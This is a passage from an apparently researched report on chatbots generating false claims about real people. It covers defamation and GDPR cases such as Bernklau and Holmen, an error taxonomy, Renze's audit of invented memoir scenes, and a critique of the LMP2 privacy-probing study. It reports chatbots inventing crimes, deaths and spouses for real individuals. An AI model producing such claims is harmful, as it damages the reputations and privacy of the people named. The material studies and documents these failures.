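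Other biographies said the subject had died, probably because many of the life stories in the training text are obituaries. Gerard Corbett, a public relations executive, wrote in a comment under Bernoff's article that ChatGPT said he had died in January 2021. It apologized when he objected, but the apology changed nothing outside that conversation. When he entered his name again, ChatGPT said he had died in 2014. The different dates also suggest that it guessed afresh each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave Kalai different birthdays.

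A second round of tests at Futurism, probably in early 2025, asked chatbots about people's marriages. Gemini told Al-Sibai, who is unmarried, that her husband was Ahmad Durak Sibai, a Syrian painter who apparently died in the 1980s. ChatGPT repeatedly said that the author Rax King was married to "Levon Honkers", a joke name that King had used on social media. Gemini told King that she was single, although she often mentions her husband online. Claude generally declined to answer. Al-Sibai's *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To* does not give model versions or say whether the chatbots searched the web.

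Al-Sibai treats these answers as inventions, but several can be traced to names. One answer gave the contributor Frank Landymore a spouse who was a composer with the same surname. Another described the contributor Joe Wilkins as a professor with a memoir, several poetry collections and two children. That description fits an American poet called Joe Wilkins well, so the chatbot probably conflated the two men. The subject of such an answer can tell at once that it is false, but may not recognise where it came from.

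### The reporter who became the culprit

In August 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau wanted to see how Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web, presented his articles. He told the video platform alugha that he had typed only his name and home town, "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen". Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot described a 54-year-old man of that name who had confessed to abusing children. Its answers also described him as an escaped psychiatric patient and a swindler of widows, expressed regret that such a man had a family, and included his real address and phone number.

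Bernklau had spent decades reporting on trials for crimes like these. In the alugha interview he mentions another answer that described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. The different ages suggest that Copilot had attached the details of several defendants to his name.

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, gives the likely explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau's name appears repeatedly beside words for the crimes he covered, and a language model learns which words occur together. It can learn that association without learning that a byline identifies the writer of the story. Thorne presumes, but could not check, that the articles were in the training text. If he is right, lawyers, judges and expert witnesses run the same risk.

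The pattern extends to politicians. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, objected to ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for a bribery scandal he had exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the statement, but he never sued, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes. Magnussen and Böhme describe a similar case involving Clyde Vanel, a New York politician who had called for a colleague to resign over sexual harassment. A model's output identified Vanel as the accused.

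Magnussen and Böhme call this an error of role, one of eight dimensions they use to classify false personal data. The examples below come from their paper and from the self-searches.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents something | Bernoff's MBA |
| Role | The event is real, but the person played another part in it | Bernklau as defendant |
| Relation | Two parties have a real connection, but a different one | A journalist married to a rapper she had interviewed |
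| Identity | The model confuses people with similar names | Joe Wilkins as a poet |
| Time | The information is out of date or has the wrong date | Bernoff as a marketing expert, as in his biographies from about 2010 |
| Location | The place is wrong | A resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, living in Britain |
| Context | Real information appears in the wrong setting | A joke name as a husband |
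| Inference | The model draws a conclusion from general traits | Single people with a spouse and two children |

One answer can fail in several of these ways at once. The dimensions describe how an answer differs from the truth, not what caused the error. Bernoff's MBA counts as an invented fact under this scheme, but it may have come from his co-author, and someone else could reasonably classify it as an inference. Because documented cases were scarce, Magnussen and Böhme drew some dimensions from the general literature on model errors and illustrated them with imaginary people. The scheme is useful as a checklist for a self-audit, but it doesn't show how common each error is.

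### Complaints and lawsuits

The most damaging errors have reached regulators and courts. In Europe most of the complaints come through noyb, a privacy group in Vienna. These complaints rely on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people have false data corrected.

In its first complaint about a chatbot, noyb said that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a public figure the wrong date of birth. The group's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) does not name the person, but Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. The Austrian regulator passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. The group's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

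The second, far more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*). ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received 21 years in prison. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT invented the crimes but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Those details are hard to guess, and their origin remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. They could have come from stored text, something he had typed earlier or luck. The Irish regulator now leads this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

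Regulators have achieved little so far. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR breaches, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

In the United States the usual route is a defamation suit. The table gives the main cases as they stood in autumn 2026.

| Case | Statement in dispute | System | Status |
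|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host embezzled money from a gun-rights group | ChatGPT | Walters lost in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist joined the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 | Meta AI | The two sides settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual assault and other crimes | Bard and later models | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
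| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general was suing a solar company | AI Overviews | A federal court returned it to state court in January 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author is serving a life sentence for murder | AI Overviews | Keene filed an amended complaint in October 2026 |

The court outcomes are weak evidence of whether the chatbots' answers were true. Mark Walters lost his case over ChatGPT's answer about him because, as 報新聞 explains, the journalist who received it had not believed it, and Walters could prove neither negligence nor harm. The court did not find that the answer was true. Self-audits can also miss such errors. Walters could not have found this one by looking himself up, because it appeared when the journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked for a summary of a lawsuit without asking about Walters.

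Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports Robby Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately biased its model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. The judge declined to dismiss the theory before seeing evidence. The chatbot's statement is a weaker kind of evidence, though, because a chatbot's description of its own programming deserves no more trust than its purported records of a divorce.

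James Keene's case is the most useful for judging current systems, because AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, draw on web pages. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has yet tested. Keene says that in May 2025 Google cited Wikipedia as the source for his supposed life sentence, although the article didn't mention one. On 15 June 2026, an Overview allegedly said he was in prison in Butner, North Carolina. In the series, Keene goes to prison to win the confidence of Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall is the one serving a life sentence at Butner. If Keene's account is accurate, a search-based system made the same kind of error in 2026 that Copilot made about Bernklau two years earlier.

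A German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, and Google was contesting the ruling in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Why blocking a name does not correct it

When Schrems asked OpenAI to correct his date of birth, the company said it could not. It could filter answers to prompts containing his name, but that would block all information about him, true or false.

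Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled a complaint from a Dutch user who wanted to see what data OpenAI held on them. In the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explains that, unlike a search engine, it does not index its training data by person. It can search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but would miss other mentions of the same person.

Even a perfect index would not have helped Bernklau, because his articles were presumably accurate and the false statement came from how the model combined them. Preventing the 
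statement by deleting the articles would have meant removing his life's work from the training text, even though none of them contained it.

Companies therefore filter the output. Magnussen and Böhme report that Copilot stopped using Bernklau's name. This creates a separate harm for a journalist, because readers and employers who search with a chatbot may no longer find his work. Filtering a name may also block answers about everyone else who has it. Methods that make a model "unlearn" data have part of the same problem, because they remove or suppress information without replacing it with correct information.

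Blocks can also fail. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations against Bernklau disappeared, but they returned within days. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that public prosecutors declined to act because no real person had written the statements. When the site's writer then asked about Bernklau, Copilot replied that an AI system had falsely accused him, citing a German broadcaster's report and several irrelevant videos. By September 2024, according to Thorne, Microsoft had added a prepared answer that cleared him. Bernklau needed national news coverage to get something like a correction.

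ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. noyb argues in its complaint that the false association may remain in the model. A person can test for this by asking about themselves again with search turned off.

Blocking also distorts measurement. Average precision excludes abstentions, so a company that blocked answers about everyone who complained would raise its score without making its model's remaining answers more accurate.

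### A year of invented memories

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports the most systematic audit of a single life. In July and August 2025, Heather Renze, a writer who had been an early employee of the software company Evernote, used several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, to draft a gift book. It had 366 first-person diary entries, each about 540 words long and built around one scene from her life. She gave the models a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records.

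In July 2026, software agents based on Claude compared every scene with those records, which include two memoirs and 353,000 words of her writing and talks. Renze judged only four items herself.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The person or setting is real, but nothing supports the scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | The records contain nothing related to it | 108 | 29.5% |
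| Contradicted | The records show that part of it is false | 19 | 5.2% |

The headline figure of 96.7 percent counts every scene that failed verification, including 335 that the records neither confirm nor refute. Some of those may have happened, so the figure is not an error rate. If they are excluded, as undecidable claims in a biography are, 19 of the remaining 31 scenes (61 percent) were false. That is no better as an estimate of the error rate, because it depends on which episodes Renze had happened to write down.

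The task also made invention almost unavoidable. A human ghostwriter with two sample entries and a list of quotations would have had to make up nearly all of the other scenes too. The result shows how readily models invent a past on request, not how often they err when asked who Renze is. Some of the inventions still follow familiar patterns. Up to five entries mention children, though she has none, and others have her sailing across oceans, apparently elaborating on the fact that she once lived on a sailboat.

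Because a model had assigned the labels, Renze had two other AI raters each judge a random sample of 60 entries. Their judgments of whether a scene was verified matched the original labels in 95 and 98 percent of cases, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost no scenes are verified. Agreement on the four-way verdict was lower, at 63 and 82 percent. One rater found contradictions in six entries of a sample where the original audit had found two, so the 5.2 percent figure is also uncertain.

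Renze also repeated the experiment in August 2026 with newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote 60 entries from the original inputs, and the raters could confirm none of the 120 scenes. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her records and instructions not to invent anything, the raters confirmed 10 of 60. A better search might have raised that number. The program chose excerpts by matching a few keywords from the day's quotation, which may often have been unrelated to any story she could tell.

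In one correction, Renze supplied knowledge of her own life that the audit lacked. The Claude agents had flagged statements about her education as false, and she confirmed that they were true. She could probably settle most of the 335 open scenes in the same way, and she names a blinded check by a human judge as the obvious next step.

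## A survey in which 303 people checked a model's guesses about them

Most people who publish a chatbot's account of their lives are writers and academics with striking errors to report. Staufer and Morehouse instead paid 303 ordinary EU residents to check GPT-4o's guesses about them. Participants each chose three facts, such as eye colour or employer, and overall judged 45 percent of the model's top guesses correct. GPT-4o was right about 83 percent of the time on five guessable attributes, such as sex and native language, but only about 7 percent of the time on ten with open-ended answers, such as an employer or a mother's name.

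A program sent GPT-4o unfinished sentences about the participants, who did not read a biography or ask the model questions themselves. Some of the sentences included the first two letters of the right answer, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

### The method behind the tool

The program, LMP2 (short for Language Model Privacy Probe), adapts an earlier method, WikiMem. Staufer designed WikiMem for open models, which let researchers see the probability a model assigns to any sentence. WikiMem takes a fact from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and writes it as a sentence, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris". It then replaces the true value with each of 100 others of the same kind and ranks all the sentences by a score. If a true value comes first, the model counts as having memorised the fact in that wording. WikiMem uses 11 wordings for each fact because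 small changes in phrasing can change the result.

Ranking by probability alone would favour common values such as London. The score for a person h and a value v therefore makes two comparisons:

s(h, v) = [L(g, v) − L(h, v)] − α × average of [L(g, v) − L(h′, v)]

- L is the negative log-likelihood of the sentence, which is lower when the model finds the sentence more probable.
- g is a generic subject, "This person".
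- h′ is a scrambled version of the name, such as "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. The average covers several of these.
- α sets the weight of the second comparison.

Staufer sets α to 1, which cancels out the generic subject and leaves the average of L(h′, v) minus L(h, v). This average measures how much more probable the sentence is with the real name than with the scrambled ones. The comparison removes some of what a model could guess from the look or origin of a name.

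Staufer tested open models on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people from Wikidata. For Llama 3.1 8B, a true value ranked first in 38.8 percent of wordings for the well-known group and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known group. The rate for the well-known group rises above 80 percent if one successful wording is enough, so the results depend heavily on the counting rule.

### How LMP2 works

Commercial chat models usually give probabilities only for text they generate, and some give none. LMP2 therefore has the model complete a sentence.

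1. The participant enters a full name, agrees not to look up anyone else, chooses three of 50 attributes and types in the true values.
2. The browser cuts each value to its first two characters, so that "Hogwarts" becomes "Ho", and sends them to a server with the name.
3. The server adds 20 random pairs of characters as decoys, and puts every pair into up to five wordings. One true value gives up to 105 fragments, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and "Harry Potter lives in Wu".
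4. GPT-4o receives each fragment with the instruction "Output only the corrected last word(s)."
5. The server adjusts each answer's probability by subtracting the result for the same fragment with "Person" in place of the name.
6. It pools the answers and ranks them, mainly by how often each one appears.
7. The participant sees the top five answers with a confidence score, and marks whether the first one, or any of them, is correct.

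The ranking uses the formula

score = 0.95 × (count / highest count) + 0.05 × average adjusted probability

If "blue" appears 10 times with an average probability of 0.6, and "brown" appears 5 times with an average of 0.9, blue scores 0.98 and brown scores 0.52. The ranking depends almost entirely on the count.

The confidence score measures how strongly the answers concentrate on one value. It is either the leading answer's share of the total or a measure of how lopsided the whole distribution is, whichever is larger. If the score falls below 15 percent, the participant sees a message that there are no meaningful associations. In early trials with two groups of ten people, users wanted a clearer explanation of the score, and the developers added one.

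Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) explain in a March follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, that LMP2 shortens the answers only to make a chat model complete the sentence. Some readers had assumed this was meant to protect privacy, but the company that runs the model still receives the person's name and the letters.

### Trials with famous and invented names

Before the main study, Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on eight models, using 100 famous people for each attribute and 100 invented names. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere Command A and three small open ones. The models' confidence was higher for the famous people than for the invented names. Staufer and Morehouse take this as evidence that the tool can distinguish stored or inferred facts from random guesses.

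Two features of the trial weaken that conclusion. The invented names combine first names and surnames of different origins, so they give fewer clues to nationality or language than most real names. There are also no right answers about invented people, so the fragments for them presumably contained only decoys, while those for famous people included the start of the right answer.

The larger models were much more accurate about famous people. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Grok-3 reached 0.54 and GPT-5 0.47, compared with 0.16 for Ministral 8B and 0.19 for Qwen3 4B.

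High confidence did not mean an answer was correct. For the net worth of famous people, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 0.85 and a precision of 0.01. For handedness, the figures were 0.73 and 0.13. Precision was low there partly because models kept answering "ambidextrous", which is true of very few people.

Some of the high precision scores are also doubtful. Grok-3 had a precision of 0.91 on famous people's phone numbers, but it is hard to believe that it knew nine in ten of them. The automatic scorer accepted an answer if a small language model rated it as similar enough to the true value, so it may have accepted wrong phone numbers that looked like the right ones. It may have accepted wrong dates too. Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o's precision of 0.83 on famous people's birthdays suggests that it had stored them, since guessing a full date of birth would succeed at most once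 in 35,000 attempts. GPT-4o surely had stored many of them, but the comparison with guessing is valid only if the scorer required exact matches. Their appendix also gives a recall of zero for the same birthdays, which is impossible if 83 percent of the answers were right.

In the main study the participants judged the answers themselves, which avoids this problem.

### What the participants reported

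In a preliminary survey of 155 EU residents, 60 percent wanted to use such a tool and another 20 percent said they might. Fewer than 5 percent thought a language model could not answer personal questions about them. Respondents were most worried about a model stating their phone number, where they live or a medical condition.

The 303 people in the main study came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Their average age was 33, 62 percent were men, and about half lived in Portugal, Poland or Italy. The 105 who used AI every day had very similar results to the rest. The tool queried GPT-4o directly, without a web search.

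| Group of answers | Top guesses judged correct |
|---|---|
| All | 45% |
| Facts the participant had seen or put online | 60.8% |
| Other facts | 32.2% |
| Participants whose name reveals their background, in their own view | 50.3% |
| Participants whose name does not | 28.4% |
| Participants with common names | 50.0% |
| Participants with rare names | 45.6% |

When a correct answer anywhere in the displayed list counted, the overall figure rose to 49 percent.

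Roughly half of the gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between facts that were online and those that weren't seems to arise because the two groups contain different kinds of fact. Participants said that their sex was online in 87 percent of cases and their weight in only 10 percent, and sex is much easier to guess. If being online made no difference to accuracy for any single attribute, the published counts imply that accuracy would still be about 54 percent for facts online and 39 percent for the rest. The other half of the gap may come from GPT-4o having stored what people posted, or from people with more typical lives posting more about themselves.

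The results for names are more consistent with the model inferring facts about people than remembering them. A model that had stored facts about individuals should do better with rare names, because fewer people share them, but this model did slightly worse with them. It did much better when a name revealed a person's national or cultural background.

Participants considered only 4 percent of the outputs a violation of their privacy, and even correct answers rarely bothered them. Still, 72 percent of the participants wanted language models to erase or correct personal data about them.

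### Guessable and open-valued attributes

The following reanalysis separates the two kinds of attribute. Staufer and Morehouse publish the number and percentage of correct answers for each attribute, which together give the number of checks. The middle column shows GPT-4o's precision for famous people, which is only a rough comparison because the automatic scorer judged those answers and could count several per person.

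| Attribute | Famous people | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99% | 101 of 107 (94%) |
| Sexual orientation | 88% | 51 of 61 (84%) |
| Native language | 92% | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Eye colour | 92% | 39 of 54 (72%) |
| Hair colour | 79% | 31 of 43 (72%) |
| All five guessable attributes | 90% on average | 265 of 321 (83%) |
| Date of birth | 83% | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Occupation | 61% | 2 of 30 (7%) |
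| Field of work | 64% | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Employer | 37% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Work location | 47% | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Mother's name | 62% | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Father's name | 54% | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Sibling's name | 32% | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Spouse's name | 75% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Child's name | 41% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| All ten open-valued attributes | 56% on average | 11 of 150 (7%) |

GPT-4o did almost as well with participants as with celebrities on guessable attributes, but its accuracy on open-valued ones fell from 56 percent for celebrities to 7 percent for participants. One would expect this if the model had stored many facts about famous people and hardly any about the participants.

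Being online did not make a fact much easier for GPT-4o to guess. Participants had seen or posted 79 of the 150 open-valued facts online. GPT-4o guessed only 11 of the 150 correctly, so it was right about at most 14 percent of those 79. It guessed the occupations of 2 out of 30 participants correctly, although 25 of the 30 said that theirs was online.

The overall figure of 45 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much GPT-4o knows about ordinary people, because it depends on which attributes they chose to check. The five guessable attributes made up 35 percent of the checks but 63 percent of the correct answers, and sex alone accounted for almost a quarter of them. If the 47 attributes that people checked were weighted equally, the average would be about 30 percent.

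The participants also avoided checking the facts they had been most worried about. Fewer than 3 percent checked their phone number, and fewer than 3 percent checked medical conditions. Staufer and colleagues suggest that people avoid sensitive items when the same list includes harmless ones such as hair colour.

Many individual figures rest on very few checks. For example, one spouse's name out of six was correct, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 percent. The pooled figure of 11 out of 150 is more precise, with a range of roughly 4 to 13 percent, though this treats three answers about the same person as independent. Staufer and Morehouse emphasise that GPT-4o reached at least 60 percent on 11 attributes. One of these is awards received, which only three people checked. Another is the number of people the participant has killed, where the right answer was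 presumably zero and GPT-4o was correct in seven cases out of eight.

There are small inconsistencies in the paper as well. The text gives 74.3 percent for eye colour where the table has 72.2, and the table implies 917 checks, although 303 people with three facts each would make 909. These do not affect the contrast between 83 and 7 percent. (Some participants may also have been wrong about themselves, for instance about their blood type.)

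### Did GPT-4o do better than naive guessing?

Staufer and Morehouse consider whether GPT-4o was simply giving the most common answer. If it had said "brown" for everyone's eyes, it would have been right only about people with brown eyes. But its accuracy remained fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, so they conclude that naive guessing can't easily explain the results. They call the analysis exploratory because some of its groups contain a single person, and they accept that clues in names may account for part of the effect.

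More seriously, the prompts contained the start of the right answer. Every decoy made of letters has at least one vowel, so none can be "bl", "br" or "gr". GPT-4o therefore received the fragment "eye color is bl" only if the participant had typed an answer such as "blue". Hardly any other eye colour starts with those letters, so a model with no information about the participant could complete the word, and it would get blue eyes right as easily as brown ones. The true letters appear in only about one fragment in 21, but they appear in every wording, so they can produce the right answer several times, while the decoys may lead to many different answers.

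Nobody has measured how much this hint raised the scores. The closest evidence is a trial in which Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of decoys, using Llama 3.1 8B and well-known people. A true value ranked first in 53.5 percent of wordings with 20 decoys and in 53.0 percent with none, when every fragment began with the right letters. They conclude that the number of decoys matters little. The result also suggests that decoys seldom compete with the true letters. They do not report a trial using only decoys, which would have been more informative.

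The same trial compared LMP2's method with the original WikiMem, which reveals no letters of the answer. For sex, a true value ranked first in 5.6 percent of wordings with WikiMem and 53.9 percent with LMP2's method. Staufer and Morehouse call the difference surprising, but the revealed letters, "ma" or "fe", probably explain much of it.

Even with the hint, GPT-4o named the right handedness in only 1 of 17 cases, although most of those participants must have typed "right" and so supplied "ri". Always answering "right-handed" would have been correct about nine times in ten. GPT-4o also got height wrong in all 47 cases. The first two digits of a height such as 178 centimetres leave only ten possibilities, so guessing the last digit at random should succeed about one time in ten. These failures probably come from the tool. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that it handles numbers and longer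 phrases badly, often reducing "New York" to "New". Some errors about birthdays and employers may have the same cause. Even excluding dates of birth, however, only 9 of the 105 answers for open-valued attributes were correct.

Names are the other obvious source of correct guesses, and they hint at more than sex and native language. A Finnish name, for instance, makes blue eyes more likely. WikiMem subtracts part of this effect by comparing similar names, but LMP2 compares each name only with "Person". For sexual orientation, "heterosexual" would be correct for most people, whatever their name.

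GPT-4o was right about participants' sex in 94 percent of its attempts, while answering "male" every time would have been right for about 62 percent of the participants. But a first name and two letters of the answer would be enough to reach 94 percent.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as guessing. Staufer and Morehouse use the word for answers that vary from one prompt to the next, and treat stable answers as a sign that the model associates something with the name. But a guess can also be stable, as when a model calls everyone right-handed without having any information about them individually.

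Staufer and colleagues are more cautious in the follow-up paper. They write that a model may arrive at a correct answer by recalling a memorised record, inferring the fact from clues, combining several indirect pieces of information, or relying on what is common in the population. They conclude that nobody can tell from the output alone which of these happened. The difference may not matter to somebody upset by a false or intrusive claim, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a company's training data included their personal details.

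### Forced answers and ordinary chats

LMP2 prompted GPT-4o to output only the completed word and removed "unknown" from the results. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can say that it does not recognise the person. The study therefore cannot show whether GPT-4o would have invented an employer or abstained if given the choice, and the 93 percent error rate on open-valued attributes does not mean that it would make false claims that often in conversation.

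It is also unclear how often the correct guesses would appear in normal use. Staufer and Morehouse point out that direct access to a model involves fewer safety filters than the public chatbot, so their results may be an upper limit. But they gave GPT-4o only a name. A user who adds a town or a job helps the model identify the right person, and may get more personal information.

Another limitation is that Staufer and Morehouse used only GPT-4o in the main study, because of cost. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is now several generations old. They tested the newer GPT-5 only on famous and invented people. For famous people, its precision on the ten open-valued attributes averaged 56 percent, the same as GPT-4o's. That gives no reason to think that GPT-5 had stored much more about ordinary people, but the study did not test this directly.

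Current assistants can also search the web, so the same question may get a different answer next month. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools save the prompts, the model version, the time and the number of requests, and show how much the answers change with the wording of the prompt.

A better test of GPT-4o's successors would assign attributes to participants at random, leave out the true letters and accept "I don't know" as an answer. For each participant, it would also ask the same questions about an invented person with a similar name, to show which answers the model could have guessed from the name alone.

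## How accurate people are about their own lives

Nobody checked what the participants in Staufer and Morehouse's survey entered about themselves. Every self-audit relies on unchecked information from its subject. Psychologists have tested people's accounts of their own past against records, and other researchers have asked people to look for errors in files about themselves.

### What people remember and what the records show

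School grades suit this kind of test because people receive many of them, care about them at the time, and can have them checked years later. In *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996) asked 99 US college students to recall their high school grades and checked 3,220 of the recalled grades. The students remembered 89 percent of their As correctly but only 29 percent of their Ds, and accuracy fell with each lower letter grade. Most errors were grades higher than the ones the students had received.

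Bahrick and his colleagues offer two explanations: people think about pleasant results more often, and good students can work out grades they have forgotten. Someone who got As in nearly everything can answer "A" for a forgotten course and will usually be right. A person's correct answer therefore does not prove that they remember the fact. A model does much the same when it gets a guessable attribute right.

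Bahrick, Hall and Dunlosky (1993), in *Reconstructive processing of memory content for high versus low test scores*, checked the college entrance scores and mathematics grades that 494 people reported, and found that accuracy fell for two years and then levelled off. Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008), in *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, conclude that forgetting and distortion are largely separate. People first forget a particular grade, then fill the gap from a general idea of what their grades were like, and most people fill it with a better grade than they received.

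A flattering memory error can cause two kinds of mistake in a self-audit. Suppose a subject got a D in chemistry but remembers a C. The subject will accept a false claim that the grade was a C, which lowers the detection rate, and reject a true claim that it was a D, which is a false alarm. Model errors are often flattering too, as when ChatGPT credited people with degrees and prizes they didn't have, so the model's output and the subject's memory may agree on the same false claim. This is a danger mainly for half-remembered details, since hardly anyone will wrongly remember earning a Harvard MBA.

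Survey researchers have found a similar bias in how people report other facts. On average, adults report themselves as slightly taller and lighter than they are, and some people who did not vote tell interviewers that they did. People get dates wrong for a different reason. They may remember a move or a new job well and still put it in the wrong year.

People should be far more reliable about their employer, their school or their children's names, because they use these facts all the time, though the grade studies did not test this. People know their date of birth only from their parents and from documents. They repeat it so often that slips must be rare, but if a parent or registrar made a mistake, they will repeat it confidently. People also learn their hour of birth or a grandfather's occupation second-hand, but they repeat these facts much less often.

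### Credit reports

A credit report lists a person's loans and payments, and lenders use it to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In 2012 the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reported on a study in which 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own reports with an assistant's help. The researchers chose participants who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. According to the law firm Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 26 percent of participants found at least one error that might affect their score.

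About four in five of the participants who then disputed errors with the credit agencies got some change to a report. The FTC reports that 13 percent of all participants saw their score change. For 5 percent, the errors may have affected whether they could get a loan or on what terms.

A change to a credit report does not always mean that the person who disputed it was right. US law requires a credit reporting agency to delete disputed information that it cannot verify in time, so an item can be deleted because a lender failed to reply. The four in five also include people who disputed several items and got only one changed. Refusals can also be mistaken, because the lender may only have checked the same faulty record again.

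The FTC later surveyed 121 participants who still had an unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the original information was correct, so they had apparently called true information false even with an assistant's help. The other 84 still believed that at least part of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to drop the matter anyway, so dropping a dispute is poor evidence that a person accepts the information.

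### Medical notes

A doctor's note mixes facts that patients know best, such as where it hurts, with facts they know only through the doctor, such as a blood count. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. About 22 percent of those invited responded. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note and answered the questions about mistakes, 21 percent thought they had found a mistake, and another 13 percent were not sure. Two fifths of those who thought they had found one considered it serious. Bell and colleagues did not check the reported mistakes against the records.

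The 21 percent is the share of patients who said they had ever found a mistake in their notes, not the error rate of the notes. The share rose from 10 percent among patients who had read one note to 27 percent among those who had read four or more.

Four in five patients were confident that they could find mistakes, but some were probably better at it than others. Among people who worked in health care, 31 percent had found a mistake, compared with 19 percent of everyone else. So had 26 percent of people with a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 12 percent of those with no education beyond high school. Doctors are unlikely to write twice as many errors about highly educated patients, so either the other patients missed errors or the highly educated ones raised more false alarms. Nobody can tell which without a second check.

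In some smaller projects, clinicians did check what patients reported about their records. In an earlier trial at a Boston hospital, described by OpenNotes, patients could comment on their notes, and 23 percent of those who commented raised a possible safety concern. Clinicians confirmed 64 percent of the items as definite or possible concerns, and 57 percent of the cases led to a change in the record or in the patient's care. The published percentages imply only about 50 such reports. *A patient and family reporting system for perceived ambulatory note mistakes* (Bourgeois, Fossa and Gerard, 2019) covers 1,440 reports from three centres. About 27 percent pointed to a possible inaccuracy, and these often led to a correction. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a review of many studies, found that clinicians approved between 50 and 80 percent of the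 changes patients requested.

When someone else checked the objections, between half and four fifths held up. It is hard to infer the false-alarm rate, the share of true statements that people object to, from this result, because any given objection is more likely to be right when the text contains more errors. Suppose a patient reads a note with 100 true statements and 2 false ones, and objects to both false ones and one true one. A third of her objections are mistaken, but her false-alarm rate is only 1 percent. If she then checked model-written biographies of herself, each with 20 true claims and 10 false ones, the same false-alarm rate would produce a mistaken objection in about one biography out of five.

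Medical notes are also a harder test of people's accuracy about themselves than most biographies, because it is easier to misunderstand a diagnosis than to be mistaken about whether you have a doctorate. Clinicians also have some reason to defend what they or their colleagues wrote, so their judgments about whether a patient is right are not fully reliable either.

### Profiles from data brokers, advertisers and phones

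Data brokers collect and sell information about people, which advertisers use to choose who sees their ads. These profiles resemble a model's output more than credit reports do, because many of the entries are guesses. Four studies asked people to judge what a company or a model had written about them.

- *What do they know about me?* (2015) showed people the profiles that three companies had built by tracking their browsers.
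- The National Consumer Law Center (2013), a US advocacy group, obtained brokers' reports on volunteers. The broker eBureau advertised its ability to estimate income.
- He, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, studied companies that search brokers' databases for a customer's details and ask the brokers to delete them. Customers judged whether the records were really about them.
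- Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, gave two Llama 3 models access to photos, contacts, calendars and locations on participants' phones. The models wrote five inferences about each person.

| Study | Judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *What do they know about me?* | Profiles of 8 interviewees and 51 survey respondents | All 8 interviewees and 23 of the 51 respondents found errors |
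| National Consumer Law Center | 15 eBureau reports | 7 had errors in income and 11 in education |
| He and colleagues | All records found for 25 customers | 41.1% about the customer, 30.7% about someone else, 28.2% unsure |
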